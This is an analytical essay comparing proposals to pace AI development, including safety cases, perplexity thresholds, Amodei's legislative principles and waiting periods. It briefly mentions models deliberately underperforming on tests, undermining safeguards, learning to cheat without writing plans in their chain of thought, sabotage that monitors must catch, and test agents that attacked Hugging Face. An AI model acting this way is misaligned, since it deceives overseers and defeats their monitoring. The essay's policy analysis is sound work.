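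A majority's refusal matters most when nobody can avoid the risk, and much less when only willing users of a narrow tool are exposed to it. But a poll is a weak substitute for a vote or a law, because people answer in seconds, hear few arguments and take no responsibility for the result. The respondents in all these public polls were also Americans, who can't consent for everyone else. Surveys measure what people accept, and their approval doesn't make a system with a hidden flaw any less likely to fail.

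Even people who want proof of safety disagree on who should judge it. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations came first and technology companies fourth. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and the technology industry came first with 28 per cent, just ahead of state governments and Congress. The answers Fox reported barely allowed for scientific organisations.

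## Proposed rules that tie AI development to understanding

A rule that limits AI development has to specify what triggers it, what the developer must show, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the evidence isn't good enough. AI companies' own policies rely on capability thresholds. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) calls this kind of rule an "if-then commitment".

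Such a commitment covers only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a danger to be measurable before it can have a threshold. The company set thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not for deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards, which it still treated as research topics. These are among the abilities that most threaten people's understanding of a model.

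Later proposals are meant to cover more. The table compares five of them, the last from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development.

| Proposal | Trigger | What developers must show | Judge | If they can't show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified | The ban continues |
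| OpenAI's safety cases, September 2026 | A frontier reinforcement learning run | Adequate alignment, containment and monitoring | OpenAI | The run waits |
| OpenAI's evolving limits, November 2026 | A shared capability threshold | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Not specified | Developers stay below the threshold |
| Amodei's principles for law, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Acceptable risk, and safety that matches capability | A government agency | The agency may block the model |
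| AI Futures Project's stopgap, November 2026 | Using AI or computing power for AI research | Nothing | The government | There is no test to fail |

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public also strongly supported building it.

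The burden of proof would fall entirely on those who want to build. But the statement is a demand of about 30 words, not a draft law. It doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, and AI researchers have been evenly split even on whether progress should be faster or slower. It also doesn't define the point at which a series of better models becomes superintelligence, so a company could train each one believing it was still permitted. In 2015, the organisers of a summit on gene editing set almost the same two conditions for using edited embryos, and He Jiankui ignored them.

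Nobody can test a superintelligent system before it exists, so scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and from weaker systems. Critics could object that this would make the ban permanent. Supporters can answer that if theory and weaker systems provide no evidence that a superintelligent system would be safe, that is a reason not to build it, as biologists concluded about mirror bacteria.

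### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, might claim that no single failure could release a poisonous gas, then support the claim with evidence about each valve and alarm.

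Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power* reports that Altman called for explicit safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs. He thought earlier company policies were useful but focused mainly on releasing finished models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

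The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September. OpenAI recommends that developers remove training tasks that a model can win by cheating, have unfinished versions of the model attack its containment, and run monitors that can pause training automatically. It also recommends hiding the model's chain of thought from automated graders. Otherwise, a model that lost marks for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down.

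A safety case could require little understanding of the model if it relied mostly on containment, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October. Monitoring requires more understanding, because a monitor has to recognise what the model is doing.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews at three stages. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

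OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It could write common standards for safety cases, but its founders would be the companies that had to meet them. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan is sufficient, but thinks carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

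### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

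log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower is better. A model choosing between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, 2026).

A small change in a model's log-perplexity score can accompany a very large change in its ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first model and the last.

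Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. His proposed rule would put the understanding view into practice by having developers agree not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. Most capability thresholds apply when testers find a particular dangerous ability, but his would apply because nobody knows which abilities are coming.

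Perplexity has some advantages over computing power, which the EU's AI Act uses for its threshold. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models every year. A perplexity limit would account for most improvements in pre-training.

However, a perplexity test would miss much of the progress made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. The other tests matter because a company at the limit would also have a strong reason to shift its effort to post-training.

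Comparing companies is difficult because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Still, HeadTopics reports that Microsoft AI measured one of its own models on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. If OpenAI published that code, other developers could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models much.

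Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Pachocki expects that near it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger increases in intelligence, so thresholds would have to get closer together.

The proposal is least developed on enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. In 2023, OpenAI suggested an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Altman and Brockman's 2026 essay doesn't give governments a specific role, although Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in September, had called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

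The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticized an earlier OpenAI proposal. It found that OpenAI had specified preemption, the replacement of state rules with federal ones, in much more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

### Amodei's answer about the extra time

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because it was unclear how people would use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment succeeds and fails, and that an extra year or two could greatly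 reduce the risk.

This is a good reason to think waiting is more useful now than it was in 2023. But it doesn't show that now is the best time to wait, because the next model may be even more informative. A developer could use the same reasoning to put off slowing down with every new model. The urgency of delay comes from Amodei's other claim, that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can understand or control it.

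His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. In November he turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- companies would assess the risks before they train, use or release a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents;
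- government agencies or licensed testers would test and audit models, and the government could block one that posed an unacceptable risk;
- independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees;
- companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait;
- the government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

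Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules.

How strict this law would be depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin said it would have set an enormously high bar for blocking a model and replaced significant parts of state law. thezvi did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's essay takes a firmer line on state law, but the power to block models would change little if the government were almost never allowed to use it.

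The evidence could also be poor. In his reply to the essay, thezvi supports audited risk reports but doesn't know how to write a requirement that a company couldn't game. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see how a company trains its models may have to take the company's word on the most important points.

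### What a waiting period achieves

A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually delay the next model by less than that, because researchers could keep working with the older one.

Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model with the help of its old one, or three months with the help of a new one. If it had to wait three months before using the new model, it would do half the work with the old model in that time, then finish the other half in six weeks with the new one. The wait would delay the next model by about six weeks, though the delay would recur with every generation.

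Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay automation. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

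By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and nobody can yet check well the assumptions they depend on about how AI speeds up research. But they suggest that slowing the use of AI in research matters more than slowing a single training run.

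### Whether safety cases come too late

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a popular proposal for pacing AI development. The proposal would require a company to convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that the model wouldn't cause harm or escape control. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop development until it addressed their concerns.

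Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find her brakes are worse than she thought. Thieves could also steal a nearly dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before auditors had anything to judge. A promise to stop later also does little to persuade rivals, while stopping now shows that a company is serious.

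These objections are strongest against rules that apply only to deployment. OpenAI's guidelines require a safety case before reinforcement learning, and Amodei's principles also cover training and security, so the objections are weaker against both proposals.

It is harder to answer Westover's claim that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them for approval. They might then approve a weak safety case, and companies would carry on as before with a certificate to show the public. METR failed to get a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, which gives this worry some support.

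In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that mature methods of assessing AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He therefore argued that companies should adopt imperfect rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He wanted critics to ask how often companies revised their rules and whether they resolved the open questions.

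Karnofsky and Westover agree that people should act before the science is mature, but disagree about how. Revising rules after mistakes works if the mistakes are survivable. For more dangerous models, a blunt limit that doesn't depend on anyone's safety case is more reliable, though it will also hold back some safe work.

As a stopgap, Westover proposes limits on how companies do AI research. The government could forbid them to use models less than six months old for this research, or could cap the computing power they spend on it at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve security and alignment, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Governments would try to negotiate an international ban on powerful AI until people knew how to build it safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage China's AI development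 to gain time, which could provoke a dangerous conflict.

### Objections about incumbents, regulators and China

Some critics think leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as arguing that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said developers should police themselves without a cartel.

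The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework from June 2026 that partly answers Le Pogam. It would cover only developers that used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so small companies would be exempt. But a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic accepts that the criteria should eventually depend on capability.

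The worry about a cartel applies more strongly to coordination between companies. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, Amodei's September plan asked the government eventually to exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards. Companies that are allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products can also agree not to compete with one another. Amodei's November proposal carries less of this risk than an agreement among developers, because a public agency would set the limits.

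Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Officials might favour one company, or block a model for political reasons. Amodei replies that decisions to block should follow a well-defined administrative process, which would prevent arbitrary and secret judgements. Lifland expects serious problems anyway, but trusts the government more than companies to weigh the public's interest against the companies' own. Government and companies are the right comparison because, without an agency, the company decides. A law could also require the agency to publish its reasons and let courts review them.

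The objection about China is that American rules would bind only American companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump dismissed Amodei's September essay with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, expressed the opposite fear, that Amodei wanted to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

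Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect it by restricting chip exports. Westover adds that Chinese developers build on American advances, so slower American progress would slow them too. But the size of the lead is uncertain. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, and Freedom Bunker reports that a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

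A six-month lead could absorb the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait, but not the many years he thinks are needed to make the risk very small. That is why he wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi asks how the company would find that out, and whether Amodei would still oppose a pause if every country joined it.

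### One model under three schemes

Suppose developers have set a limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70. They may go below it only if monitors catch at least 99 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage when testers tell the model to hide them. A company is pre-training a model that will reach 0.69, but in tests of an early version the monitors catch only 90 per cent.

Under OpenAI's scheme, the company should stop before 0.70 and improve its monitoring. It could redesign the model so that more of its reasoning appears in text, or build monitors that don't need the text. In the meantime, it could keep making its existing models more capable through post-training, because that wouldn't lower their perplexity. OpenAI's essay doesn't specify who would stop the company if it carried on towards 0.69.

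The scheme also has a timing problem, because perplexity measures progress in pre-training, while much of the behaviour that monitors have to catch develops in post-training. The company would have to test an early version after some post-training or rely on results from an older model, and the finished model might be harder to monitor than either.

Under Amodei's principles, the company would have to provide a risk assessment before training. Licensed testers would check the 90 per cent figure, and evaluators inside the company could find out whether the company had left out worse results. An agency would then decide whether missing one attempt in ten was an unacceptable risk, and could block the training if it was. If the agency allowed the company to finish the model and use it internally, the company could not use the model to help improve its successors for at least 60 days, and the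 agency could extend this period until monitoring improved.

The AI Futures Project's stopgap, the six-month rule, would bar the company from using the model for AI research until it was six months old, regardless of what the monitors caught or how well the model did on the test. On its own, the rule would let the company finish and sell a model that failed the test. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block models, which would close that gap. Under the international ban that he and Westover prefer, the company would not be training the model at all.

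### What would happen if safety research stalled

If a proposal would let AI development continue indefinitely without further progress in safety research, it doesn't make understanding the limit.

The Statement on Superintelligence passes because its ban would continue, as does the international ban that the AI Futures Project wants. Pachocki's limit on perplexity passes for pre-training if developers keep to the agreement, but they could still make models more capable in other ways. OpenAI takes a similar position on fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

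Waiting periods fail this test because, unless an agency extended them, they would end on schedule whether or not anyone had learned anything. A cap on computing for AI research also fails unless it is set at zero. Both would slow development, but developers' abilities would still determine how far it went. They may still be worth having for the extra time, especially while nobody can make a reliable safety case.

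Safety cases and Amodei's proposed power to block models may or may not tie AI development to understanding, depending on what the responsible agency requires. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls for blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If the agency required developers to predict and explain a model's behaviour, their understanding would limit how far development goes. If it accepted strong containment instead, the limit would be their ability to control the model. If it approved any model whose developer had filed the right documents, developers could go as far as they were able to build.
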